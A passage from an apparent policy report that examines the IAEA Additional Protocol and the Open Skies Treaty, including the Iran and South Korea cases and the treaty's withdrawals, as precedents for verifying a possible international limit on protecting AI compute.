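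The first is research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, such as spinning empty centrifuges to test their bearings. The fuel cycle runs from mining uranium to disposing of spent fuel. If the government funds, authorises or controls the research, the state must describe it in general terms and say where it takes place. For purely private research, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to find out, and only if the work concerns enrichment, the reprocessing of spent fuel, or the treatment of certain wastes. Basic and theoretical science is exempt.

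States must also provide a map of each nuclear site and describe every building on it, including its use. This rule directly addresses the problem at Al Tuwaitha, because a building next to a declared reactor must now appear on the map, and labelling it falsely is itself a breach.

An annex lists 15 manufacturing activities, and a state declares each location that carries one out and the scale of its operations. About half the activities concern enrichment, including making centrifuge rotor tubes, the thin cylinders that spin inside the machines. The others include making nuclear-grade graphite, flasks for moving spent fuel, and hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material.

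Every quarter, a state must report its exports of the equipment listed in a second annex, with the quantity, destination and date. The importing state confirms a delivery only if the IAEA asks. A state must also give its general plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years, once the responsible authorities have approved them, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention requires notice of next year's production. Ten years is long enough to cover the building of almost any plant, although a government could delay formal approval to conceal a project.

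These entries are most useful in combination. Suppose a state declares a workshop that makes 6,000 rotor tubes a year and an enrichment plant that installs 2,000 centrifuges a year, each with a single tube. Breakage or stockpiling for later expansion may explain some of the 4,000 extra tubes. If they don't explain them all, the state may have a second plant, and the IAEA has a reason to ask about it even if no inspector has seen such a plant and no uranium is missing from the accounts. The chemical declarations seldom allow this kind of inference.

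The IAEA also compares declarations with other evidence, such as procurement records and environmental samples. It tells states that fuller declarations should lead to fewer questions later, which gives an honest government some incentive to report more than the minimum.

### What the negotiators left out

Neither annex covers general dual-use equipment. The export list, which the Board had already adopted in 1993 for voluntary reporting, covers only items specially designed or prepared for nuclear use. Both annexes therefore omit flow-forming machines, which can shape centrifuge rotor tubes but also rocket casings and car wheels. They also omit the high-strength metals and carbon fibre that centrifuge makers buy. A state may stockpile such machines and materials without telling the IAEA.

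The protocol also does not require states to declare weaponisation, the work of turning nuclear material into an explosive device. Its definition of fuel-cycle research covers work from the conversion of uranium to the treatment of waste, but not shaped explosives, detonators or the computer modelling of a bomb. The negotiators knew the subject mattered, because inspectors had found such work in Iraq. But members without nuclear weapons have promised not to build them, so declaring weapons work would have meant admitting that they had broken that promise. A list of related lawful work, such as explosives research for mining, would have been long and would have taken the agency far from nuclear material, on which its authority rests.

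Rosenthal and colleagues say the lists were kept short to limit costs and the impact on industry, and they consider the lists the clearest example of that compromise. In 1992 the agency's staff proposed that states report both exports and imports of sensitive equipment and that inspectors verify the reports. The final text requires states to report exports, without systematic verification.

Private property was another obstacle, because governments doubted that their constitutions would let them compel firms outside the tightly regulated nuclear industry to answer questions or admit inspectors. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in the second volume of the same history, trace the phrase "every reasonable effort" to this worry. The phrase also applies to access to private laboratories and workshops, so a state's duty is weakest where it has the least control.

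An agreement on AI preparations would face a worse version of the same problem. The negotiators of 1997 could list equipment that had hardly any use outside the nuclear industry. But many industries use tunnelling machines, chillers and transformers, so a declaration limited to items specially designed for hardened data centres would miss most of what a state needed.

The agency's staff can still come across weapons work in other ways. Before South Africa admitted to its past programme, they investigated a test shaft in the Kalahari Desert that lay under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance. The agency's questions about the shaft and one other facility were part of the reason the government disclosed in 1993 that it had built and dismantled six bombs. At the time, South Africa let inspectors go wherever they asked, which few states would promise in advance.

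### How complementary access works

The Protocol gives the IAEA a right of entry called complementary access. One of the longest arguments of the negotiation was over its purpose. The first drafts listed the places inspectors could visit but, with minor exceptions, did not specify the grounds for a visit. Japan, Brazil, Egypt and others wanted to allow access only to resolve a question or an inconsistency in a declaration. Australia, Sweden and several others objected that this would defeat the aim of finding hidden work. The United States argued that inspectors needed nearly unrestricted access at nuclear sites, to check that no building concealed a covert programme, and also needed to follow up suspicions elsewhere.

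The compromise gave inspectors broad rights where the state already admits to having nuclear material and narrower rights everywhere else.

| Location | Purpose of the visit | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site | Assure the absence of undeclared material and activities | Look, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, apply seals |
| Mines, waste stores and other declared places with nuclear material | The same | Also count items, measure material and examine records about it |
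| Closed-down facilities | Confirm that they remain out of use | The same as on a nuclear site |
| Declared places without nuclear material, such as laboratories and listed factories | Resolve a question or inconsistency | Look, take samples, use detectors, examine production and shipping records |
| Any other location that the IAEA specifies | Resolve a question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples first, and look or use detectors only if the samples leave the matter open |

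Inspectors must normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If they are already on a nuclear site for an inspection or a design check, they can ask to enter any other building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Two hours may be enough to lock away papers but not to dismantle a row of centrifuges and clean the room. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by comparison, a host that uses every delay can hold off a challenge inspection for five days.

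In the case of the missing rotor tubes, the IAEA would first ask the government to explain. It must allow time for an answer unless delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. If the answer did not settle the matter, the IAEA would send written notice of its reasons and planned activities. Inspectors would then go to the workshop, with government officials if the government wished, and compare production records with shipments. The government could ask for managed access to protect trade secrets.

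Suppose the shipping records mention a warehouse that appears in no declaration. The IAEA may request access to it, but at first its inspectors may only take samples, usually by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Tubes that have never held uranium would leave no uranium on the cloth. If the samples don't resolve the question, the inspectors could then ask to look around. But laboratories often take weeks to analyse samples, and someone could have moved the tubes by then. The state may also say that it cannot provide access, in which case it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring location or by other means.

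This falls short of a right to search anywhere. Sampling is a sensible first step for detecting secret enrichment, because uranium dust is hard to remove and analysts can learn a great deal from single particles. It would do little to detect preparations that involve no nuclear material, including all preparations to protect AI compute. A comparable right in an AI treaty would have to start with visual inspection.

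The Additional Protocol's procedure has a large advantage over a challenge inspection because IAEA staff decide whether there is a question to resolve, and no government has to accuse another in public. Brazil proposed that only a "significant" inconsistency should justify a visit, but the committee rejected this so that states could not block visits by arguing over the word. The staff must consult the state where practical, and the Board can restrain them if they abuse their power, but they don't need a vote before a visit.

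Article 4 also forbids the IAEA to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically". Many governments thought the agency applied its older accounting rules too rigidly, returning each year to reach a conclusion about every stock whether or not the visit was worthwhile, and they did not want the same routine at hundreds of laboratories and factories. The text defines neither adverb, and Rosenthal and colleagues note that some delegations did not understand the difference between them. Germany had suggested choosing sites by random sampling, but the United States objected that this contradicted access on a selective basis. The committee left the choice to the agency's judgement.

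The OPCW's random draw, by contrast, gives even an unsuspected chemical plant some chance of a visit. Selection by judgement lets inspectors use what they know, but it means they almost never visit an unremarkable factory. To verify a cap, inspectors would have to establish a total, not just investigate anomalies, so a ban on systematic checking would seriously handicap them.

### A conclusion about a whole state

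For a state with only a standard safeguards agreement, the IAEA can conclude each year that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. If the state also has an Additional Protocol, the agency can conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use, which it calls the broader conclusion. To reach it, staff must find no sign that anyone has diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activity anywhere in the country. They use declarations, inspection results, satellite images, trade data and published research to assess the state as a whole instead of one plant at a time.

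The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024. Of these, 137 had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The agency drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them, including Morocco for the first time. For 61 others, it could vouch only for declared material. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that the agency again drew the broader conclusion for 75 states in 2025, with 63 evaluations still under way.

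A state can lack the broader conclusion without being under suspicion. The evaluation takes years, and it can fail for reasons outside the government's control. The agency could not draw the conclusion for Ukraine in 2025 because the war kept its inspectors from reaching some material that Ukraine had declared earlier. It found no sign of a weapons programme in Ukraine.

The conclusion means that a broad search found no sign of hidden work, though some may still exist. Its value therefore depends on how likely the search was to find such work. That likelihood is fairly high for a working enrichment plant, which needs uranium, unusual equipment and specialists, but much lower for a desk study of bomb design. A comparable statement about AI compute would also rest on many sources, and whoever issued it would have to say which preparations they could reasonably have expected to notice.

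Joining the Additional Protocol is voluntary, and 144 states had one in force in June 2025, according to the IAEA. *Additional Protocol*, a reference guide from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies last updated in October 2024, lists eight states with significant nuclear activities that had not begun to negotiate one: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Syria and Venezuela. Some governments consider the older safeguards sufficient, and Egypt has refused to accept further safeguards until Israel joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the region becomes free of nuclear weapons.

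### South Korea's undeclared experiments

South Korea's protocol took effect on 19 February 2004, which made its first declarations due in mid-August. That month the government told the IAEA about previously unreported experiments. In 2000, scientists at a state research institute in Daejeon had used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, to about 10 per cent on average and as much as 77 per cent in places. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge. The agency's investigation also covered an experiment in the early 1980s, when researchers in Seoul separated less than a gram of plutonium.

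These quantities were tiny. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, which is more than a hundred thousand times what the laser team produced. But the team had shown that it could reach high enrichment, and that skill is part of a country's latent capacity. In November 2004 the Board called the failure to report the work a matter of serious concern, but it welcomed South Korea's cooperation and did not refer the case to the Security Council. By 2008 South Korea had received the broader conclusion.

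The experiments used nuclear material, so South Korea should have reported them under its older agreement. The Protocol added a deadline and a wider set of questions, which obliged officials to find out what their own laboratories had been doing. Governments joining an AI agreement would probably make similar discoveries, because few know in detail what their companies have built or bought. The case also suggests that a treaty should offer a lenient way to correct old omissions. If every late admission brought a finding of violation, officials who discovered an omission would be tempted to keep quiet.

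### Iran's withdrawal from inspection

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in December 2003 but did not bring it into force. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, and again from 2016 under the 2015 nuclear deal, which also capped Iran's uranium enrichment.

In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit two places that Iran had never declared. Iran refused, and in June the IAEA's Board called on it to cooperate. Inspectors reached the first place in August and the second in September, a wait of seven months or more, although the IAEA had a right of access on 24 hours' notice. The samples they took still contained particles of processed uranium, similar to those found a year earlier at a warehouse in Turquzabad, near Tehran.

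The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), a comprehensive assessment requested by the Board, concluded that Iran had given no technically credible explanation for undeclared nuclear material and activities at Turquzabad, Lavisan-Shian and Varamin, the last of which was one of the two places in the 2020 dispute. The agency judged that all three were part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The particles at Varamin had therefore survived for well over a decade, and the agency took about five more years after sampling them to reach a formal assessment. This work helps establish what happened in the past, but it is far too slow for a treaty whose members need to react within months.

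By then the agency had lost most of its ability to monitor Iran's current nuclear work. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying its protocol and modified Code 3.1. Since then it has sent no updated declarations, and inspectors have made no complementary access visits. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (June 2026), inspectors have also had no access since February 2021 to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. The agency therefore cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has.

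On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and the agency planned to inspect it on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. When the attacks began, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors have not been able to verify the stock since.

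Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law in July 2025. It agreed to new inspection procedures in Cairo in September and declared them void in November. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant at the beginning of June, but they reached none of Iran's other declared facilities in the period covered by the June report. On 10 June the Board adopted a resolution, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), in which it regretted that Iran had failed for a year to remedy its breach. The vote was 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions.

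Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats have said they believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets in 2025. Under modified Code 3.1, Iran would have had to report the plant when it decided to build it. Without that rule, the agency learned of the plant one day before the war.

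The two sides blame each other for the impasse. At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran says talks on monitoring cannot go ahead under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat*, 2026).

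Iran had been restricting inspectors for years before it was bombed, so its argument explains only part of its conduct. But the argument raises a problem for a limit on protecting AI compute. Such a limit would exist to keep data centres open to attack, and declarations would tell potential attackers where they are. Israel and the United States presumably had their own intelligence and may not have needed Iran's declarations. Even so, a government that expects an attack has a motive to stop reporting, and that motive is strongest in a crisis, when its treaty partners most need the reports.

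### Advanced capability with a clean record

The Additional Protocol sets no limit on nuclear capability. A member may build enrichment plants, separate plutonium and train as many specialists as it likes, provided it declares them and keeps the material in peaceful use. Iran's enrichment to 60 per cent at declared plants exceeded the limits of the 2015 deal but did not breach the Protocol.

Japan is the usual example of a state with great latent capacity and an excellent record. It has had a protocol in force since December 1999 and has held the broader conclusion for about two decades. It enriches uranium and owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it in Britain and France but more than eight tonnes in Japan. By the IAEA's yardstick of eight kilograms per bomb, the domestic stock would be enough for about a thousand bombs. Japan would still need to design a weapon and turn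 the plutonium into a usable form, and it has given no sign of wanting to. Its breakout time is nevertheless much shorter than that of a state with no plutonium, and the broader conclusion does not reflect this difference.

This is consistent with the treaty's aims, since its members have a right to peaceful nuclear energy and the inspectors' task is to detect misuse. If the same approach were applied to AI compute, each government would learn what its rivals had built, and might get years of notice of a large underground project. The project would still be lawful, so a rival that objected would know more about it but could not accuse the builder of breaking an agreement.

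### What the nuclear-weapon states accepted

The five nuclear-weapon states have no duty to accept comprehensive safeguards, and the other governments did not want to take on new burdens while those five did nothing. The committee's chairman spoke of "a certain degree of parallelism" between the two groups. Britain presented a text on behalf of all five that let each choose the measures it considered useful and compatible with its obligations. The United States warned that the five would agree to no more. Australia wanted them at least to consult the IAEA before choosing, but China and Russia opposed this and the chairman dropped the proposal.

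The United States offered the most. In May 1997 its delegation read out a letter from President Clinton accepting the whole text except where it involved information or locations "of direct national security significance to the United States". The American protocol took effect in January 2009 and covers civilian nuclear facilities. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies notes that the United States decides for itself when and where to apply managed access. Because the United States is already known to have nuclear weapons, the stated purpose of visits there is to help the IAEA develop techniques for use in other countries.

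Britain and France apply the measures to activities linked to states without nuclear weapons, and inspectors may visit those sites. China and Russia report on their nuclear trade and cooperation with such states, but their protocols give inspectors no physical access to facilities. India, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, has a protocol that covers little more than exports. These five states are counted among the 144 with a protocol in force, so that figure overstates how widely governments have accepted the full model.

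An agreement on AI compute would most need to cover the United States and China. The American national security exclusion would be hard to accept, because a government could plausibly say that any large AI data centre has direct national security significance. The Chinese version of the protocol would leave the other side with declarations it could not check on the ground.

The weak US and Chinese protocols reflect the special position of the nuclear-weapon states and do not prove that the two countries would refuse inspectors everywhere. Both admit OPCW inspectors to their chemical plants under a treaty that bans the same weapons for every member. A limit on AI preparations would likewise bind both sides equally. But chemical weapons were losing military value when governments agreed to give them up, whereas the United States and China regard advanced AI as a source of future power, which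 makes their nuclear protocols the more worrying precedent.

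## What could Open Skies flights see, and what could they not?

The *Treaty on Open Skies* gives each member the right to fly an unarmed aircraft with agreed sensors over any other member, and all members can get copies of the pictures. It sets no limit on weapons, forces or factories, and it doesn't require members to declare what they have. Although the United States and Russia accepted the Additional Protocol only on special terms, each let the other's military photograph any part of its territory from the air for almost two decades.

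### From Eisenhower's offer to the treaty

In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union photograph each other's military sites from the air, so that neither needed to fear a surprise attack. The Soviet Union soon rejected the plan, which its leader Nikita Khrushchev called espionage. He had some reason to object, because much about American bases was already public, while secrecy was one of the Soviet Union's military assets. An equal right to look would therefore have benefited the Americans more.

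President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in 1989 for all members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. In *Open Skies*, a history and technical study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Dunay, Krasznai and colleagues (2004) report that the talks ran in parallel with those on the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which capped tanks, artillery and combat aircraft. This may help to explain why Open Skies sets no limits of its own, since its flights could help to check the limits set by other treaties.

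Governments signed the treaty in Helsinki in March 1992, but it could not take effect until every state with a large flight quota had ratified it. Russia, Belarus and Ukraine did not do so until 2000 and 2001. According to NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies*, the last required ratification came on 2 November 2001, and the treaty entered into force 60 days later, on 1 January 2002. In the meantime, the signatories flew nearly 400 test missions.

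### One flight, from notice to pictures

Suppose Norway wanted to fly over Russia while Russia was still a member. It notifies Russia and all other members at 9 a.m. on a Monday. Its team may arrive no earlier than 9 a.m. on Thursday, 72 hours later. The notice gives the point of entry, the aircraft, the names of the team and the approximate length of the flight, but not the route. Russia must acknowledge the notice within 24 hours and may insist on supplying the aircraft itself (the "taxi option").

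When the Norwegian aircraft lands, Russian officials confirm that covers are still blocking its sensors. The crew can remove the covers only from outside the aircraft, so nobody can take pictures on the way in. The Russians may then inspect the aircraft and its sensors, but must finish at least four hours before take-off. If Russia supplies the aircraft, the Norwegians inspect the sensors instead.

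The Norwegians reveal their route only after they reach the airfield. If they hand over the mission plan at 1 p.m. on Thursday, they can take off no earlier than 1 p.m. on Friday. Russia has four hours to accept the plan or propose changes, and it may propose them only because of unsafe weather, an unusable airfield or a plan that breaks the treaty's rules. Those rules forbid circling over one spot, flying too low for the aircraft's sensors, or coming within ten kilometres of the border with a non-member. No change may put any point in the country off limits. If the route crosses a firing range, for instance, Russia can stop the firing or suggest a different height, route or time, but it cannot close the range to observation.

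If the two sides still disagree eight hours after Norway submitted the plan, Norway may abandon the flight without having it count against its quota. Norway must then explain its decision in writing to the other members, as Russia must if it prohibits a flight outright. The treaty offers no quicker remedy, so a host that is willing to take the blame can stop a flight.

The Russian officials on the aircraft include one at each sensor station, two monitors and an interpreter. The pilot may leave the agreed route only for reasons such as bad weather, a technical fault or a medical emergency. The aircraft may not carry equipment for intercepting radio signals. The Norwegians must finish the flight within 96 hours of arriving, which gives them until 9 a.m. the following Monday.

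The pictures stay on board until the flight is over, and nobody may transmit them. Under the original rules, which were written for film, officials seal each roll in the presence of both sides. Norway then has ten days after leaving Russia to develop the film, with up to two Russian officials watching. Russia receives a copy, and any other member may request one.

### Who could fly over whom

Each member has a passive quota, the number of flights it must accept in a year, and an active quota, the number it may carry out. A state's active quota can't exceed its passive one, so a government that wants to carry out more flights than that must also accept more. The United States had a passive quota of 42, as did Russia and Belarus, which the treaty counted as a single member. Germany, France, Britain and Ukraine had 12 each, Norway had seven and Portugal two.

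Another rule kept large states from using up a neighbour's whole quota. A member's flights over another could not exceed half its own active quota or half the other's passive quota, whichever was smaller. If Germany had 12 active flights, it could conduct at most six over Russia and Belarus.

Members negotiate the distribution of flights each year. In the first distribution, the treaty allowed three quarters of the full quotas, so Russia and Belarus had to accept up to 31 flights a year, of which the United States could fly eight. Russia and Belarus could fly four over the United States and 22 over ten other members, nearly all in Europe. In a 2020 statement coordinated by the European Leadership Network, 16 retired commanders and defence ministers put the total since 2002 at 1,517 flights.

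These numbers suit a state that already knows where to look. A 5,000-kilometre flight photographing a strip 20 kilometres wide would cover 100,000 square kilometres, or about 0.6 per cent of Russia. Even 42 such flights a year, with no overlap, would cover only about a quarter of the country. The flights could check what was happening at a known base or factory, but they could not establish that no others existed. In the terms used for declarations, they were much better at checking correctness than completeness, and the claims they checked had to come from another treaty or a state's own intelligence.

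### What the sensors could resolve

The treaty permits four types of sensor and limits the sharpness of each.

| Sensor | Finest permitted resolution | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Panoramic and framing cameras | 30 centimetres | The general type of a vehicle, and military infrastructure |
| Video cameras | 30 centimetres | The same objects, in real time |
| Infrared line scanner | 50 centimetres | Heat from vehicles and industrial plants, by day or night |
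| Sideways-looking radar | 3 metres | Buildings, airports and ships, through cloud and darkness |

Resolution here means the smallest distance between two objects at which they still appear separate. In a photograph at the 30-centimetre limit, two crates 30 centimetres apart would just be distinguishable, while crates closer together would merge into one. If the ground is divided into squares with sides of 30 centimetres, a lorry 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide fills about 320 of them, enough to show its shape and distinguish it from a tank. A person seen from above fills only two or three squares.

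Dunay and colleagues explain that the negotiators chose limits that would let analysts reliably identify major weapon systems but not study them in detail. An observer could count the tanks at a depot but would learn little about their armour or electronics. The treaty also requires every sensor to be commercially available to all members, so no state can gain an advantage from secret technology.

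A camera sharper than the limit allows looks much like a permitted one, so the parties needed a way to verify resolution. They set a minimum operating height for each camera, because a camera that resolves 30 centimetres from 2,000 metres resolves about 15 centimetres from 1,000 metres. To find that height, experts flew each type of aircraft over a calibration target, a pattern of bars of different widths, and worked out the finest pattern the camera could separate. Any member could take part in this certification. The host must also provide a target near the airfield where the pre-flight inspection takes place, and either side can ask for the aircraft to fly over it on the day. If bad weather forces an aircraft below a sensor's minimum height, the host may order that sensor to be switched off.

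The certification procedure is one of the treaty's more useful inventions for a limit on readiness. Rival militaries agreed on a numerical limit to what a sensor could reveal, then tested the sensor together. A government that fears inspectors will learn too much might accept such a sensor more readily than a human inspector.

Infrared would have added most to what the cameras show about industry, because a factory's heat can show whether it is running, while a daylight photograph shows only that it exists. Dunay and colleagues thought infrared images would be especially useful for watching military exercises and production plants at night. Radar is limited to a much coarser resolution than photographs. The lorry that fills 320 squares in a photograph fills only three or four on radar, so an analyst could see a new building but not what stood beside it.

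In practice, members relied on cameras. For two decades, regular flights over Russia did not use infrared, the most informative sensor for judging industrial activity. The treaty barred infrared until 2006 unless both sides agreed to it. *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Graef's chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reports that only optical and video cameras were in use at the end of 2021. By then a new German aircraft with an infrared sensor was undergoing certification flights (Fiorenza 2021), but Russia was about to leave the treaty.

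### What a host could hide

A host knew at least 72 hours ahead that a flight was coming, but it learned the exact route only about 24 hours before take-off. Until then, it could use the point of entry and the approximate distance to rule out many destinations. A government with a few sensitive sites could also prepare all of them as a precaution.

A day's notice gave the host enough time to drive vehicles into sheds, cover equipment with tarpaulins, postpone a missile test or send workers home, so flights were poorly suited to monitoring things that could be moved. If the pictures showed 40 tanks at a depot, there were at least 40, but a picture of an empty yard was only weak evidence that the depot had none. The IAEA normally gives the same notice before complementary access, while a host can delay a challenge inspection at a chemical plant for up to five days.

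Construction is far harder to hide, because nobody can fill in a large excavation or remove a new railway spur, power line or row of cooling towers overnight. According to Dunay and colleagues, the images could help to assess transport infrastructure and industry. The cameras took overlapping pictures from slightly different angles, which let analysts measure heights. By comparing pictures from two successive years, analysts could work out how far a building had risen or roughly how much soil had been removed from a hillside.

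This suits a limit on preparatory steps better than it suits most arms control, since the slowest preparations usually involve building something. The same would be true of the visible parts of an AI data centre. But the flights had two weaknesses that higher resolution would not fix. They could not show what was under a roof, such as whether a warehouse held spare transformers or furniture. They also could not establish what a structure was for, since a large tunnel looks much the same from above whether its owner intends to store grain or computers in it.

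Underground work is easiest to see during digging, which produces heaps of rock, heavy traffic and open pits. Once it is finished, the main visible signs may be an entrance, a road and some ventilation shafts. The IAEA routinely uses satellite images but still could not say exactly where Iran's Isfahan plant was. Annual photographs of a site could miss the most revealing months, or show the work without making its purpose clear.

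### Disputes over access

Members argued much more about where aircraft could fly than about what the pictures showed. The most persistent dispute concerned Kaliningrad, a small, heavily militarised part of Russia between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 Russia limited flights over it to 500 kilometres. Davis reports in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* that Russia blamed the limit on a Polish flight that year, which it said had endangered civil aircraft. Other members replied that the limit broke the treaty and reduced coverage of an important military area. Kaliningrad is roughly 200 kilometres from end to end, so an aircraft could still make two full passes, but it could observe less in one visit than before.

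Another dispute concerned the rule against flying within ten kilometres of a non-member's border. After its war with Georgia in 2008, Russia recognised the Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states. It then argued that they were non-members and, from 2010, barred flights along its border with them. The United States and others rejected this because they considered both regions part of Georgia, which was a member. In 2012 Georgia responded by refusing all Russian flights.

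The territorial dispute between Georgia and Russia in effect stopped regular observation flights over all member states in 2018. Members decide by consensus in the Open Skies Consultative Commission, their joint body in Vienna, and they could not agree on that year's flight quotas. Under the treaty, the previous year's distribution should continue if talks about a particular state fail, but no regular flights took place.

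The United States also imposed restrictions. In 2017 it limited the length of Russian flights over Hawaii, where the US Pacific Fleet has its headquarters, and withdrew overnight accommodation at two air bases that Russian crews used. Russia then reduced the number of airfields open to American aircraft. In 2019 it refused a US-Canadian flight over a military exercise, citing safety, and said the Americans had turned down an alternative time. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research organisation, also lists Russian limits on flights over Chechnya and on flight altitude over Moscow.

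It is hard to say how serious these breaches were. Davis notes that, in the public versions of its compliance reports, the US government expressed serious concern from 2005 to 2017 but did not formally find Russia in violation until 2018, under the Trump administration. No other member thought Russia's conduct bad enough to endanger the treaty. Most of Russia's territory remained open, and in February 2020 Russia let Estonia, Lithuania and the United States fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad.

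Still, the restrictions covered places that other governments especially wanted to see. Russia justified them under real provisions on safety and borders, which made them hard to condemn outright. An agreement on AI preparations would need safety exceptions too, since inspectors can't walk freely around high-voltage equipment or a tunnel under construction. It would also need someone with the authority to decide quickly whether a host was using an exception honestly, which Open Skies lacked.

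### How the United States and Russia left

The United States announced in May 2020 that it would withdraw, citing Russian violations, and left on 22 November. Twelve European governments expressed regret, although they shared the concerns about Russia. The retired commanders and ministers had warned that an American exit would let Russia keep photographing US forces in Europe while the United States could no longer fly over Russia.

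Russia worried about the reverse imbalance, because America's allies remained members and could still collect pictures of Russia, which Moscow expected them to pass to Washington. It asked the other members for legally binding promises not to share data with the United States or close any of their territory to Russian aircraft, including areas with US bases. Sixteen European states rejected the demand at the end of December 2020 but were willing to keep discussing it in Vienna. Russia announced in January 2021 that it would begin to withdraw.

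Joe Biden, the new US president, had criticised the American withdrawal when he was a candidate. But his administration concluded that rejoining while Russia was still in violation would send the wrong message. It would also have required either a two-thirds vote in the Senate or a legally doubtful way around that vote. The administration told Russia on 27 May 2021 that the United States would not return. Russia submitted its formal notice of withdrawal three weeks later and left on 18 December.

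Free sharing of pictures was one of the treaty's attractions, because it gave small states the same information as large ones. Once a major power left, sharing became a reason for its rival to leave too. Negotiators who want a shared record should therefore agree in advance on what happens to past and future data when a member withdraws.

### What the remaining members do

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe's page *Open Skies Consultative Commission* lists 32 remaining members. The Belarusian foreign ministry estimates that the two withdrawals removed 80 per cent of the territory the treaty had covered (BelTA, *MFA*, 2025). Nearly a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, according to Graef, and NATO members do not fly over one another, so they have few places left to observe.

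Bosnia and Herzegovina has become a regular destination. In July 2025 a team from Spain, Portugal, the Benelux countries and Romania flew over it in a Romanian aircraft, according to the Spanish Defence Staff's *The Spanish Verification Unit Participates in an ‘Open Skies’ Observation Flight* (2025). The Bosnian defence ministry announced further flights for June and September 2026, according to the news agency FENA's *Bosnia and Herzegovina to host international Open Skies observation flight* (2026) and a later FENA notice. These missions keep crews trained and procedures in use, but participants learn little from them about the forces that worry them most.

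Belarus is still a member but has no observation aircraft, because it used to fly with Russia. It says it asked Germany and Romania about leasing one and that they refused to discuss this in current circumstances. Members failed to agree on a final document at the review conference in October 2025. According to *OSCC Review Conference* (Permanent Mission of Iceland in Vienna, 2025), the eight Nordic and Baltic members blamed Belarus alone and said they would look towards full implementation of the treaty once Russia's aggression against Ukraine had ended.

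### Did satellites make the flights redundant?

In 2004 the treaty aircraft still had better cameras than commercial satellites, with a resolution of 30 centimetres against 60 for the best satellites, according to Dunay and colleagues. Davis notes that by the time the United States withdrew, military and commercial satellites could often match or surpass the pictures from treaty flights. Satellites also return to the same place far more often. A treaty aircraft might photograph a building site once a year, whereas a buyer of commercial images can follow the work from week to week. Commercial radar satellites have also long produced sharper images than the treaty's three-metre limit for radar allows.

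Aircraft have a technical advantage over satellites in infrared imaging. The sharpness of an image depends on the width of the mirror or lens compared with the wavelength, and the heat that buildings give off has a wavelength about 20 times that of visible light. Dunay and colleagues calculated that a satellite would need a mirror at least five metres across to match the treaty's 50-centimetre resolution limit for infrared. An aircraft is hundreds of times closer to the ground, so it needs only a small scanner. This would be a strong argument for the flights, but the treaty's members did not use infrared regularly.

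Supporters also point out that an aircraft can fly below cloud. This advantage is limited, because the aircraft must stay above the minimum height for its sensors, and low cloud can still block the view. Radar satellites can see through cloud in any case, though their images are harder to interpret than photographs.

A stronger argument for the flights is that both sides share the data. When both have checked the camera, watched the flight and kept copies of the pictures, the host can hardly claim that the other side forged them. A government with secret satellites may be reluctant to publish their best images because they reveal what the satellites can do. Commercial images avoid some of this difficulty because anyone can buy them, but the seller operates under one country's laws, and a rival country may not trust its pictures or its willingness to sell them in a crisis. Davis adds that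 the flights gave small countries without satellites an independent source of information.

The flights also put both sides in one aircraft, which Graef and Moritz Kütt, researchers at a peace institute in Hamburg, described as the treaty's unique feature, according to The Moscow Times (2020). The US Congress apparently took this contact seriously too, since it ordered the incoming Biden administration to explain how it would replace the lost contacts between militaries as well as the lost intelligence. Officers who have worked together may find it easier to clear up a misunderstanding, but the benefit is hard to measure. Two decades of shared flights did not settle the dispute over Kaliningrad or keep the United States or Russia in the treaty.

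The flights therefore add more for countries without capable imaging satellites of their own. Portugal and Estonia, for example, gained pictures they could not otherwise have taken. The United States and China both have large satellite fleets, so a similar arrangement over AI sites would give them few new daylight photographs. They would gain more from infrared images and from a record that both governments had agreed was genuine, which they could cite when one accused the other of excavating a site.

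## When have treaties limited readiness itself?

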